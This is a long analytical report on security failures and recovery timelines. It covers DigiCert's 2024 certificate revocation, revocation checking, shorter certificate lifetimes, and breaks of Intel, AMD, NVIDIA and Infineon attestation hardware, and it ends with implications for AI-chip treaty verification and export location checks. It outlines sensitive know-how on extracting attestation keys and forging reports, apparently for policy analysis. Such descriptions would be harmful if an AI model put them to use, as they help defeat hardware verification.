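DigiCert's failure in July 2024 involved a method customers use to prove they control a domain. DigiCert gives the customer a random value, and the customer creates a subdomain with that value as its name. The name has to begin with an underscore, but for almost five years one of DigiCert's systems did not always add it. DigiCert (2024) traced the error to a redesign that began in August 2019. Engineers unknowingly fixed it on 11 June 2024 while simplifying the software. When an outsider asked about the random values, DigiCert found nothing wrong, and it discovered the error only after the outsider persisted.

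DigiCert told customers that the danger was negligible, because a random value was extremely unlikely to match an existing subdomain by accident. A commenter on Mozilla's bug tracker pointed out that someone could create the match deliberately, because some services let anyone create a subdomain under the service's own domain. A user of such a service could ask DigiCert for a certificate for that domain, create a subdomain with the random value and pass the check. A service can prevent this by refusing names that begin with an underscore, but only if CAs require the underscore. The 24-hour deadline was therefore justified, even though most of the certificates had gone to the domains' rightful owners.

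DigiCert had to revoke 83,267 certificates belonging to 6,807 customers. Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert: Delayed revocation of 1910322*, gives the times in UTC:

| Date and time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 29 July, 02:17 | DigiCert reports the problem publicly |
| 29 July, 22:36 | DigiCert tells customers it will revoke within 24 hours |
| 30 July, 11:33 | DigiCert learns that a customer has gone to court |
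| 30 July, 19:01 | The court forbids revocation of that customer's certificates |
| 30 July, 19:52 | DigiCert postpones all revocations, to 3 August at the latest |
| 3 August, 20:47 | DigiCert confirms that it has revoked all 83,267 |

The customer was Alegeus, which runs payment systems for American health benefits. *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024) quotes its argument that it had to coordinate the change with hundreds of clients, and that its contracts generally promised them much more than 24 hours' notice. Alegeus asked for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant at short notice, sometimes after hearing only one side. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), the applicant must show that it would probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that it would probably win the case, that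 the balance of fairness favours it, and that the order is in the public interest. Alegeus argued that millions of people could lose access to their healthcare accounts, that a week's delay would hurt nobody, and that DigiCert was entirely to blame.

DigiCert's published terms allowed it to revoke without notice when industry rules required it, but Alegeus relied on a separate master agreement that was, by its own terms, the entire contract and apparently had no relevant clause on revocation. A reader of the article asked what danger the delay posed, given that Alegeus had confirmed in court that it had ordered its own certificates. The point was fair for these certificates, but a company that can't replace a certificate within a day will have the same difficulty when someone steals its key.

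The order covered one customer, but DigiCert postponed all the revocations within an hour. Hospitals, telecoms companies and cloud providers had already told it that they expected serious disruption. Once it allowed one customer a delay, many others claimed to be exceptional too. Staff could not assess the claims fast enough, so on 1 August they gave every customer that had not already finished until the final date. Google told DigiCert that it had no authority to grant an exception, but that it was not demanding a particular course of action and would not punish DigiCert for this delay alone.

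The revocation took 118 hours by DigiCert's count. Critics thought the count should have started no later than the first public report, which would make it about 138 hours. DigiCert had spent most of those 20 or so extra hours waiting for the only team with access to the data, identifying the certificates, and emailing customers. Some customers never saw the warning, and others took it for a phishing attempt.

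The CA/Browser Forum's slides suggest requiring CAs to oppose such orders in court, and perhaps publishing the names of customers who seek them. One participant in the discussion of Rowley's report proposed revoking first and notifying customers afterwards, which would leave no time for a lawsuit but would take every affected site offline. A more promising idea, from Ryan Dickson of Google, was for a CA to check each domain in several independent ways, so that a flaw in one method would not invalidate the certificate. DigiCert liked the idea but pointed out that it would not help customers replace certificates faster.

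### Why browsers miss a revocation

Online revocation checks do little against an attacker who can block the CA's answer, because most browsers then load the page anyway. If browsers refused to load it, thousands of websites would become unreachable whenever a CA's server failed. The CA can also learn from these checks which sites a person visits. Chrome stopped making routine online checks in 2012, and Let's Encrypt shut down its status servers in 2025.

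With stapling, the website fetches a recent signed answer from the CA on whether its certificate has been revoked, and sends it with the certificate. This is faster and more private than having the browser ask the CA. It does not stop a thief with a stolen key, who can leave out the answer unless the browser requires one.

Browser makers can instead send revocation data to users in advance, so the browser doesn't need a reply from a server during an attack. Chrome's list contains only a selection of revoked certificates. Mozilla's CRLite system, which reached desktop Firefox in 2025, covers nearly all of them with about 300 kilobytes of data a day.

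The original CRLite design achieves this with a series of filters. Mozilla collects all current certificates from the public logs and the revoked ones from the CAs' lists. It compresses the revoked set into a small filter that catches every revoked certificate but also wrongly flags some good ones. Because Mozilla has the full list of certificates, it can find these errors in advance and put them in a second filter. That filter also makes a few errors, which go into a third, and so on until none are left. Firefox now uses a more compact version of this idea. Users still need a browser that receives updates, and many non-browser programs never check for revocation.

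### Forty-seven days

Shorter certificate lifetimes limit the damage even if nobody notices a revocation. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted to reduce the maximum lifetime in stages. *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3* (Zacharopoulos, 2025) records that 25 of 30 certificate issuers supported Apple's proposal and the other five abstained. The dates and limits in the first two columns below come from Helme's *shorter certificates are coming*.

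| Certificate issued from | Maximum lifetime | Average time left after a key theft | Replacements per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days | 0.9 |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days | 1.8 |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days | 3.7 |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 24 days | 7.8 |

The last two columns assume that a thief steals the key at a random time and that the owner replaces the certificate on its last day, using a new key each time because renewing with the old one would not stop the thief. The 200-day limit was in force in July 2026, according to a CA/Browser Forum ballot text (2026). In December 2026 the next reduction is three months away, and some 398-day certificates issued before the 200-day limit took effect will remain valid until April 2027.

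An owner with 1,000 certificates will therefore have to replace almost 8,000 a year, up from about 900. TWCA, a Taiwanese CA that abstained, objected that the step from 100 days to 47 was too drastic. In a statement quoted in AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*, it warned that websites unable to automate replacement might give up encryption. Browsers show a much more alarming warning for an expired certificate than for an unencrypted page, so a struggling owner might find it easier to drop encryption.

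Supporters of shorter certificate lifetimes reply that the burden will make owners automate. DigiCert told Mozilla that offering free automation had not persuaded most large companies, and that shorter lifetimes would force them to automate. DigiCert sells certificate-management products, so it stands to gain from this change. Its own incident still supports the argument, because DigiCert blamed the delay mainly on customers who replaced certificates by hand.

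However, automatic renewal does not guarantee fast emergency replacement. Most Let's Encrypt customers used automated software in 2020, but 44% of the affected certificates were still in place at the deadline. Some of DigiCert's automated customers also could not meet their deadline. Ordinary renewal software runs on a schedule and does not detect that a CA is about to revoke a certificate.

Let's Encrypt concluded in 2020 that CAs needed a way to tell this software to renew certificates early. The result, an extension called ARI, became an internet standard in 2025. DigiCert had not yet added ARI when its own crisis began, and adding it was the only improvement the company promised in its report on the delay. Google said at the time that few CAs and website owners used ARI.

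Even a 47-day certificate lasts far longer than the 24 hours allowed for an urgent revocation. The rules therefore do not require CAs to revoke certificates that last a week or less. Let's Encrypt issued its first six-day certificate in 2025. With such a short lifetime, a stolen key is useful for only a few days, but the website must renew its certificate so often that an outage of several days at its CA could take the site offline.

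## Broken hardware attestation and security chips (2018–2026)

A processor's keys come from a secret that its maker built into the chip, so its owner can't replace a stolen key with any new one, as a website's owner can. If a flaw exposes the keys, the maker has to issue new ones to the same chip and get relying parties to reject the old ones. Intel has done this several times since 2018. Other breaks have been harder to repair because the weakness was in the silicon or in a device that nobody can update.

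| Break | Maker told | Public told | Days between | Repair for hardware already in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foreshadow (Intel) | 3 January 2018 | 14 August 2018 | 223 | New microcode and new keys |
| EUCLEAK (Infineon) | 19 April 2024 | 3 September 2024 | 137 | None for YubiKeys already sold |
| EntrySign (AMD) | 25 September 2024 | 3 February 2025 | 131 | Update from the computer's manufacturer |
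| TEE.fail (Intel, AMD, NVIDIA) | | October 2025 | | None planned by Intel or AMD |
| MilanLaunchy (AMD) | 6 January 2026 | 12 May 2026 | 126 | Firmware from 2021, which an owner can remove |

### Version numbers and keys

Most of these processors offer confidential computing, which runs a program or a whole virtual machine in a protected area that even the computer's own operating system should be unable to read or change. Intel's older technology, SGX, protects single programs in areas called enclaves, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect virtual machines. Remote attestation lets a distant customer learn which software started in the protected area and how up to date the processor's own code is.

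The maker assigns a security version number and raises it after fixing a serious flaw. The number is useful only if an outdated processor can't report a false one. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) explains that AMD's early design did not prevent this. Each chip had one fixed key, and the version number was just a field in the signed report. Someone who extracted the key through an old flaw could report any version, and updating the chip did not help because the key stayed the same.

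With SEV-SNP, AMD tied the attestation key to the firmware version. The chip starts from a secret seed and hashes it repeatedly, fewer times for newer firmware. In a simplified example with one piece of firmware and versions up to 255, version 5 receives the seed after 250 hashes and version 6 after 249. Version 6 can compute version 5's value by hashing once more, but version 5 can't reverse a hash to compute version 6's value. An attacker who breaks version 5 can therefore forge reports for versions up to 5, but a relying party that requires version 6 will reject them.

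To restore trust after a flaw, the maker writes new firmware or microcode (the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions) and raises the version number. The updated processor then gets new attestation keys, and relying parties stop accepting the old version. Intel calls this process TCB recovery, after the "trusted computing base", the parts that must work correctly for the protection to hold. According to Fortanix, a company that sells confidential-computing software, Intel publishes a new signed list of insecure versions with every security update. Each relying party must decide whether to refuse those versions.

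### Foreshadow and Intel's recovery

On 3 January 2018 researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium told Intel about a flaw that let attackers read the contents of SGX enclaves. A second team, with members in Israel, the United States and Australia, reported the same flaw on 23 January. *Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) describes the two discoveries as independent, so an attacker could plausibly have found the flaw too.

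The flaw also exposed the enclave that holds a processor's attestation key. The researchers extracted the key and used it to convince a remote party that a program was running inside SGX when it was running outside, under their control. To protect users' privacy, Intel had designed the signatures so that nobody could tell which processor in a large group had made one. Relying parties therefore could not pick out the forgeries, and one broken machine was enough to cast doubt on all the others. The attack was also unlikely to leave traces in ordinary logs.

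Intel released new microcode before the flaw became public on 14 August, and matching operating system updates came out that day, according to a company statement quoted by eWeek. The microcode cleared secrets from the processor's fast memory whenever a program left an enclave. Anjuna, another confidential-computing company, reported that Intel also raised the version number and stopped its attestation service from accepting the old group of keys. It advised customers to protect their stored data with new keys, since an attacker might already have the old ones.

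The recovery worked, but Intel soon had to repeat it. In 2020 researchers published SGAxe, another attack on SGX, and The Hacker News (2020) reported that Intel would again invalidate every attestation key it had signed.

### How long old versions stayed trusted

The slowest part of an SGX recovery was getting updates to owners. SGX computes its keys before the operating system starts, so an update delivered through Windows could not raise the version number. The new microcode had to come in an update to the BIOS, the software that starts the computer. Each manufacturer had to prepare and test the update for each of its models, and owners often had to install it by hand.

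van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, in *SoK*, a study better known as SGX.Fail, measured the delay. They downloaded all the BIOS updates they could find from six manufacturers and looked for the microcode that fixed six major SGX flaws. HP had fixes available for half of its models within 25 days of a flaw's disclosure, while Lenovo took 125 days. The median manufacturer took 52. These figures are optimistic, because they leave out models that never received a fix and say nothing about when owners installed one. For ordinary software, by contrast, an earlier study had found that 78.8% of flaws had a fix by the day of disclosure.

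Intel therefore faced the same choice as Estonia and the browser makers. If it withdrew trust quickly, it would cut off honest owners who couldn't update yet. It planned to complete the recovery for a group of flaws disclosed on 9 August 2022 by 7 March 2023, 210 days later. Two months after the disclosure, its attestation service still gave vulnerable machines the status "TRUSTED". After Van Schaik's team complained, Intel brought the date forward to 29 November 2022 for some machines. Popular servers and desktops followed in January.

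The delay affected Secret Network, a blockchain then worth about $150 million that kept transactions private by processing them in SGX enclaves. Every approved machine received the same master secret. The researchers registered a vulnerable server, which passed attestation, and extracted the secret. They could then have decrypted every private transaction since the network's launch in 2020, although they tested this only on their own transactions. The operators blocked new machines and switched to a new secret. This protected future transactions, but someone else could already have copied the old secret, so users had to assume that all their past transactions were exposed.

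PowerDVD, a program for playing high-definition films, accepted customers' computers even when Intel's service correctly reported that they were out of date. Most of its customers were not technical, and many would probably never have installed a BIOS update. The researchers extracted an attestation key from an old machine, used it to forge a report, and obtained the keys for decrypting discs. Even perfect warnings from Intel would not have prevented this, because the relying party had decided to ignore them.

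Van Schaik and colleagues recommend that developers plan for recovery, for example by giving each small group of users a different key so that one theft does less damage. Intel has since let operating systems raise the version number on newer SGX platforms, so those platforms no longer have to wait for a BIOS update.

### EntrySign: a flaw in the update check

Recovery depends on the processor accepting microcode only from its maker. In September 2024 Google researchers told AMD that they could bypass this check on its processors through a flaw they called EntrySign.

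Before checking an update's signature, AMD's processors ran the update through CMAC, a message authentication code, when they should have hashed it. CMAC is secure only if its key stays secret, since anyone who has the key can compute collisions.

Every processor needs the key to check microcode, and AMD used the same key from its first Zen processors until at least the fourth generation. Solar Designer (2025), in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, quotes the Google team's explanation that someone would eventually have extracted the key from a chip. But it was already public, as the worked example in a NIST publication. The team could therefore make microcode that the processors accepted as AMD's own. An attacker with administrator rights on a server could use such microcode to break the protection of its confidential virtual machines.

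| Date | Days since AMD learned of it | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 September 2024 | 0 | Google tells AMD |
| 13 December 2024 | 79 | AMD releases the first fixes to computer makers |
| 21 January 2025 | 118 | A leaked update reveals that a flaw exists |
| 3 February 2025 | 131 | AMD and Google announce the flaw |
| 5 March 2025 | 161 | Google publishes the details and its tools |
| 7 April 2025 | 194 | AMD adds its newest generation, Zen 5, to the list |

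ASUS caused the leak by accident when it mentioned the fix in its notes on a BIOS update. Tavis Ormandy, one of the finders, pointed this out on a public mailing list and complained that AMD had not let him see the patch beforehand. ASUS deleted the note within about a day. An embargo that covers many manufacturers depends on all of them keeping quiet.

The late addition of Zen 5 was potentially more serious. Zen 5 owners who checked AMD's list in February would have found no reason to worry, and the fix for the server version was not due until April.

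AMD replaced CMAC with a secure hash function. It had to deliver the change through the BIOS, because a small security processor inside the chip must install the new check before the main processor can load any microcode. On AMD's third- and fourth-generation server processors, virtual machines can confirm the repair from the higher version number in the attestation report.

Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explained in April, 14 months after the announcement, that computers without the BIOS update can't verify microcode signed in the new format. Updated versions of Linux give these computers the last compatible microcode, from October 2025. Computers that never get the BIOS update therefore remain exposed to EntrySign and miss microcode fixes for later flaws.

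AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes released between November 2025 and January 2026 for a flaw in the firmware behind SEV-SNP. For one processor family, AMD listed a separate flag instead of raising the boot loader's version number, so a relying party that compared only that number could not have told patched firmware from unpatched firmware. In 2026 AMD also published *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, which gives the version values that relying parties should require, and *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, which concerns some Zen 5 products. In June it acknowledged in *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* that a malicious host could undermine the integrity of virtual machines on its fourth and fifth server generations. Firmware or microcode updates can repair most flaws like these, and relying parties can then use the versioned keys to check the repair,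 provided that the root seed is still secret.

### A root seed that updates cannot protect

In May 2026 Shen and Qin reported that they had used only software to extract the root seed from Milan, the first AMD server processors with SEV-SNP. Anyone with a chip's seed can compute its key for every firmware version, including those AMD has not released yet.

The attack has two parts. The first, MilanLaunchy, uses flaws in old firmware to run unauthorised code on the chip's security processor. The second, BadFuse, exploits a weakness in the hardware that stores the seed. Shen and Qin told AMD about MilanLaunchy on 6 January 2026 and about BadFuse on 8 April. AMD asked for an embargo on MilanLaunchy until 12 May.

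AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* calls MilanLaunchy a legacy attack that firmware has blocked since 2021. This offers some reassurance to an owner protecting their own server, but not to a remote party who distrusts the owner. The owner can reinstall the old firmware, extract the seed and then sign a report with the newest version number, which the versioned keys were supposed to prevent.

Every Milan chip has its own seed, so an attacker who extracts one can impersonate only that chip. A customer could reasonably keep trusting chips that an honest operator has always held. But the customer can't use an attestation report to confirm that a chip's owner has never extracted the seed, because forged reports also carry valid signatures.

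None of the changes Shen and Qin discuss would repair Milan processors already in use. They recommend better protection for the stored seed and changes to the chip's permanent start-up code, both of which require new silicon. They also consider computing each key from the firmware's contents as well as its version number, so that altered firmware would get the wrong key. AMD would then have to give up some flexibility, such as issuing several firmware releases under one version number.

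Intel has had a related problem on a smaller scale. heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* reported in 2024 that a researcher had read an SGX root key out of inexpensive Gemini Lake Celeron processors, but described an attack as unlikely.

### Cheap attacks on server memory

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks that let someone with physical access to a server break its protection without opening the processor. Each attack uses an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and its memory. The processor encrypts what it writes to memory, but Intel and AMD chose a method that always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted value. An observer can therefore learn something from repeated values without breaking the encryption.

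Earlier researchers had estimated that the equipment cost around $170,000, which suggested that only governments and well-funded laboratories needed to worry. The new attacks were much cheaper. Shen and Qin describe Battering RAM as a low-cost device for DDR4, an older type of memory, that bypasses a start-up check meant to catch similar attacks. WireTap attacked SGX on Intel servers. TEE.fail worked on the current DDR5 memory with equipment costing less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

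TEE.fail did the most damage to attestation. The researchers obtained secret attestation keys from fully updated machines with trusted status. On Intel's TDX, they extracted the Intel-certified key used to authenticate the machine's other attestation keys. On AMD's newest servers, they bypassed a feature AMD had added to stop attackers from exploiting repeated encrypted values.

TEE.fail also affected NVIDIA, whose chips do much of the world's AI computing. A GPU in confidential mode works with a protected virtual machine on the main processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a relying party on an Intel system checks two reports, one from the processor about the virtual machine and one from the GPU. The TEE.fail team used an extracted key to forge the processor's report, which let them run AI workloads without protection while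 still passing NVIDIA's attestation. A genuine GPU with an uncompromised key could not prevent this, because the attestation also depended on another company's chip.

Ordinary TCB recovery can't fix this. Raising the version number would give the updated machine new keys, but an attacker with an interposer could extract those too. Intel can revoke only the keys it knows to be stolen. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's user forum, Elod asked what an owner should do after such a theft, how long relying parties would take to reject the stolen key, and whether physically inspecting the machine and then locking it away could be part of the answer.

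SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue mitigations. Both companies regard physical attacks as outside their threat model, the set of attacks a product is designed to resist. Shen and Qin note that the usual threat model for confidential computing covers malicious software, including a hostile operating system, but generally excludes people who can open the machine.

The companies have a reasonable case if the customer rents a server in a large data centre, which has guards and cameras. The most likely attacker there is a remote hacker or another tenant. SecurityWeek also stressed that TEE.fail requires physical access. But many customers buy confidential computing because they don't want to have to trust the operator, who can always open the machine. Goodin (2025) wrote in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that blockchains, cloud services,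 AI, finance and defence contractors all rely on these products.

The argument for leaving out physical attacks also depends on the machine being in a guarded data centre, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that an attestation report doesn't show where the machine is. A customer may receive a valid report from a machine in the attacker's office and assume that it came from a guarded data centre. The paper proposes that the cloud provider sign a second report, from a security chip in its servers, which the customer matches with the processor's report. This would stop a fraudster from passing off a private machine as part of a known cloud, but it would not help a customer who distrusts the provider, because the provider controls both the building and the second signature.

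New processors could use memory encryption that doesn't produce the same ciphertext each time it encrypts the same data, and that detects altered or outdated data. Servers already in use encrypt memory in hardware, so the practical defence for them is to control physical access.

### EUCLEAK and devices that keep their flaw

Infineon's security chips had another serious flaw besides the weak RSA keys of 2017. On 19 April 2024 Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab began disclosing a leak in Infineon's code for ECDSA, a common elliptic-curve signature method. The time taken by one step of the calculation varied slightly with a secret number. An attacker who had the device for a few minutes could measure its electromagnetic emissions and later work out the private key. The attack, called EUCLEAK, needed about €11,000 of equipment, according to Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security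 keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks*.

NinjaLab believes that every existing version of the library was vulnerable, and that the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations at the highest level. Roche's *EUCLEAK* slides (2025) list 77 certification reports for only 18 chips, so evaluators had many chances to examine much the same code. Unlike the designers of confidential computing, they were also supposed to consider attackers with physical access. Švenda suggests that one reason evaluators can miss such flaws is that laboratories have the equipment and can see the code, but don't have enough time to understand it fully. Roche had only outside access, but he worked on the project from 2022 to 2024 and continued after his first attack failed. He made progress after finding an older smartcard with a similar chip that he could program himself.

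EUCLEAK also weakened a common workaround for the 2017 flaw. CERT/CC had advised owners of affected Infineon chips to switch from RSA to elliptic curves. That was still good advice, because anyone could attack a weak RSA key using only the public key, whereas EUCLEAK requires the device itself. But both implementations came from the same supplier and had passed through the same certification system, so switching to elliptic curves provided less independence than it seemed to.

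The best-known affected product was the YubiKey 5, a token for logging in to websites. Biometric Update's *Side-channel vulnerability found in legacy Yubikey firmware* lists several other products from its maker, Yubico, including a device that stores keys for servers. On 6 May 2024, 17 days after the disclosure began, Yubico released firmware 5.7, which replaced Infineon's cryptographic library with Yubico's own. Yubico had probably started work on the change before the disclosure, since 17 days is hardly enough time to write and test a new cryptographic library.

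The new firmware protected only new tokens, because owners can't update the firmware of a YubiKey. Yubico blocks updates so that attackers can't install malicious firmware, and EntrySign shows that this concern is justified. But this also means that a flaw lasts until the owner buys a replacement.

Most owners had little reason to replace their tokens quickly, because an attacker would have to take the token, open it, measure it and return it before the owner noticed. NinjaLab advised people to keep using their tokens, since stolen passwords were a much greater danger than cloned hardware. Roche also listed protections that work without new firmware, such as requiring a PIN or having websites check the token's use counter, which can reveal a copy. However, the need for physical access is hardly an obstacle when the attacker owns the device.

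Infineon's own repair took longer. SC Media reported that the company confirmed a tested patch on 26 July, 98 days after disclosure began. As far as NinjaLab knew, the patch had not passed a certification evaluation when the lab published its findings in September. By March 2025, most of Infineon's chip families had corrected versions, according to Roche, and Germany's BSI had certified repaired versions of Infineon's Trusted Platform Modules. The oldest family had no corrected version, although it accounted for 41 of the 77 certification reports. Roche also said that Infineon had made no public statement. Owners of passports, hardware wallets for digital money or cars containing these chips therefore had no simple way to learn whether the flaw affected them.

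Even hardware that can accept updates may stop receiving them. AMD (2024) marked two flaws in an older generation of server processors "No fix planned". Švenda mentions a flaw in Intel's built-in security module that was never entered in the public vulnerability database because the product was out of date. A relying party that searched the database would not have found the flaw.

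## What the timelines mean for treaty verification hardware

The table below measures each case's timeline from day 0, the earliest firm date in that case. This is usually the day the maker learned of the flaw or, failing that, the day the news came out. "No record" means the accounts of the case don't give a date for that step.

| Case | Who detected it, and day 0 | Relying parties knew (days) | Use blocked (days) | Half the fleet repaired (days) | Old trust withdrawn (days) |
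| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROCA in Estonia | Academic researchers; 1 February 2017 | 210 | 275 | By 310, among cards used online | 424 |
| DigiNotar | The company; 19 July 2011 | 40 | About 47 | No record | 105, for most certificates |
| SHA-1 | Academic researchers; 2005 | 0 | About 11 years, for new certificates | Under 11 years | 12 years in browsers; end of 2030 elsewhere |
| Debian keys | Luciano Bello; 13 May 2008 | 0 | Never | About 175 | Never |
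| Heartbleed | Google, then Codenomicon; 21 March 2014 | 17 | Never as a whole | No record (27% of popular sites' certificates in three weeks) | About 6 years, by expiry |
| Symantec | A mailing-list post; 19 January 2017 | 0 | About 450 | No record | About 640 |
| Let's Encrypt | Its own staff; 29 February 2020 | Within 5 | 5, for 56% | 5 | 90 |
| DigiCert | An outsider's question; 29 July 2024 | Under 1 | 6 | No record | 6 |
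| Foreshadow | Two academic teams; 3 January 2018 | 223 | No record | No record | No record |
| Intel SGX flaws of 2022 | No record; 9 August 2022 | 0 | 112 at the earliest | No record | No record |
| EUCLEAK | NinjaLab; 19 April 2024 | 137 | Never | No record | When owners replace the device |
| EntrySign | Google researchers; 25 September 2024 | 131 | No record | No record | No record |
| TEE.fail | Outside researchers; October 2025 | 0 | No record | No repair planned | No record |
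| MilanLaunchy | Shen and Qin; 6 January 2026 | 126 | No record | No repair for extracted seeds | No record |

Entrust is missing because Google acted on six years of small failures, so there is no discovery date to count from.

Chip makers learned of five of these flaws in confidence: ROCA, Foreshadow, EUCLEAK, EntrySign and MilanLaunchy. People who relied on the chips heard about them 126 to 223 days later, with a median of 137 days. A bank faces some risk from criminals during such a wait, but a state that relies on reports from a rival's data centres has a bigger problem, because the chip maker may well be based in the rival's country, whose government could hear of the flaw months before the state does.

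Blocks were complete within a week only in the DigiCert case and, roughly, in the DigiNotar case once the news was out. DigiCert had issued the certificates and could cancel them itself. The column for half the fleet is nearly empty and has no dates for processors. The best repair data come from identity cards and websites, so any estimate for AI chips has to rely on those.

### What the proposals would build

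In one family of proposals, AI chips record their own work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes chips that sign a certificate for each job, stating which code and data produced which model. The host (the state whose data centre holds the chips) might leave out an incriminating certificate, so each certificate could also record how many chip-hours the job took. If the other side knows how many chips there are and that they run almost continuously, it can detect missing certificates because the recorded chip-hours will fall short of the expected total.

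*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this kind of attestation on AI chips as still needing research before governments could rely on it. It treats NVIDIA's H100 as the most relevant product so far, because the protected area is on the AI chip itself. Baker and colleagues are more pessimistic. They expect that, without a major effort, security features built into AI chips will have design flaws that nobody can repair. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 across Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies. On-chip reporting is only one of their six layers of verification, alongside taps on the network between chips, sensors for things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and ordinary intelligence work.

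Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would put the checking in a separate part. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a small "guarantee processor" that monitors the AI chip, inside an enclosure that reveals tampering or disables the chip in response. Anyone could inspect the design. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes possible uses, including checking a chip's approximate location and limiting the computing used to train a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) envisages an international authority updating these functions remotely, and suggests a timeline of three to five years for versions built directly into AI chips.

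The FlexHEG reports describe a device that would accept new firmware only if at least *k* of *n* named parties had signed it. To stop hosts from ignoring updates, the chip would need a periodic licence that specifies the oldest acceptable version. A host could still ignore an urgent fix until its current licence expired, so a three-month licence would allow a delay of up to three months.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest a stricter arrangement in which all the major states or blocs sign each update. Firmware would expire after about a month at first, and later perhaps after three months. A device with expired firmware would lock down or, more gently, fall back to a restricted mode that nobody can revoke. Petrie and Aarne warn that nobody could patch a flaw in that mode without the owner's cooperation.

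Baker and colleagues note that if the chip designer is untrusted, the parties also need a safe way to generate keys and must stop the designer from using its usual power to sign firmware. They conclude that the system needs a secure way to revoke keys. If the hardware itself is flawed, they say the parties could revoke keys where that helps, stop using the chips, or rely on other verification methods. They give no time limits for these options, but they put the cost of replacing four million H100s at $120 billion, or $30,000 each.

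In *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues put more weight on equipment around the chips. They think a few years of serious work could make rules about data-centre computing verifiable. Several monitoring devices, each with its own root key, would observe the same computers, so a cheating host would have to fool all of them. If a host has a 20% chance of defeating one mechanism and an independent 5% chance of defeating another, it has a 1% chance of defeating both.

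That arithmetic holds only if the mechanisms fail independently. If both contained the same faulty cryptographic library, as many unrelated products did in the ROCA case, the chance could be as high as 5%. Buying from different suppliers does not rule this out, because they may have bought the same library.

### Chip location checks in US law

Location checks may cover many AI chips before any treaty does. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, is meant to stop smugglers from taking exported chips to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 chips there in 2024 and 2025. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), exporters could comply with the bill through inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chip.

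The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements potentially infeasible in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said NVIDIA staff had told him privately that the company could meet them. NVIDIA did not respond to questions about this. In December 2025 it had announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in.

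Rehman (2026) writes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March 2026 would require a security mechanism on exported chips within a year of becoming law. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill's "periodic" audits would give smugglers time to move things, whereas nuclear inspectors arrive at random or at short notice. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* on 4 December that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. In November, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills being considered for it.

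A location signal relies on a key in the chip. A server in a known place sends an unpredictable number, which the chip signs and returns. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the signer is within about 1,500 kilometres. But the reply only shows where the key is. A smuggler who had extracted the key could leave a cheap computer near the server to answer for a chip on another continent. If the extraction method worked on the whole product line, regulators would need the inspections after all.

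*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that location checks could eventually support international agreements that restrict advanced chips to responsible users. An export law would provide practice in managing the keys of a large fleet, but little practice in getting a rival to agree to a repair, because the exporting country would run the scheme on its own terms.

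### A host with physical access

Estonian cardholders and most website owners had reason to fix the flaws, because they wanted working cards and secure sites. A host that intends to break an agreement would rather keep the flaw, and it can physically open the machine. Harack and colleagues conclude that unrestricted physical access by a capable state undermines every form of hardware governance. They advise assuming that any system has exploitable flaws unless experts have scrutinised it for years or decades.

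The repair date therefore means less than it did in the civilian cases. A host that had extracted a chip's root seed, as was possible on AMD's Milan processors, could make an unrepaired chip look repaired. The other side could be confident of the repair only if someone it trusted had watched the chip since before the flaw became usable, or had installed a new chip.

Inspectors could supervise the re-keying of some chips but hardly all of them. Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to check a data centre thoroughly once, then return for replacements, random checks and sites the other side has doubts about. They consider it infeasible to inspect millions of chips in full at short intervals, and re-keying an entire fleet under supervision would require something close to that.

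A good tamper-evident enclosure would help, and Petrie and Aarne think engineers could adapt existing methods to make one for AI chips within one to three years. They found only four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for the physical protection of cryptographic equipment, and are unsure how well even these would resist a state. But an enclosure for AI chips would not have to be perfect, because a host that opened thousands would risk leaving traces on some.

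Random sampling can also catch secretly altered devices, but it can miss a flaw in the approved design. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors take apart one in every 1,000 new devices. If someone had secretly altered 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one. But when the flaw is in the design itself, every device has it and still matches the approved design exactly, so devices with the ROCA flaw would have passed this test.

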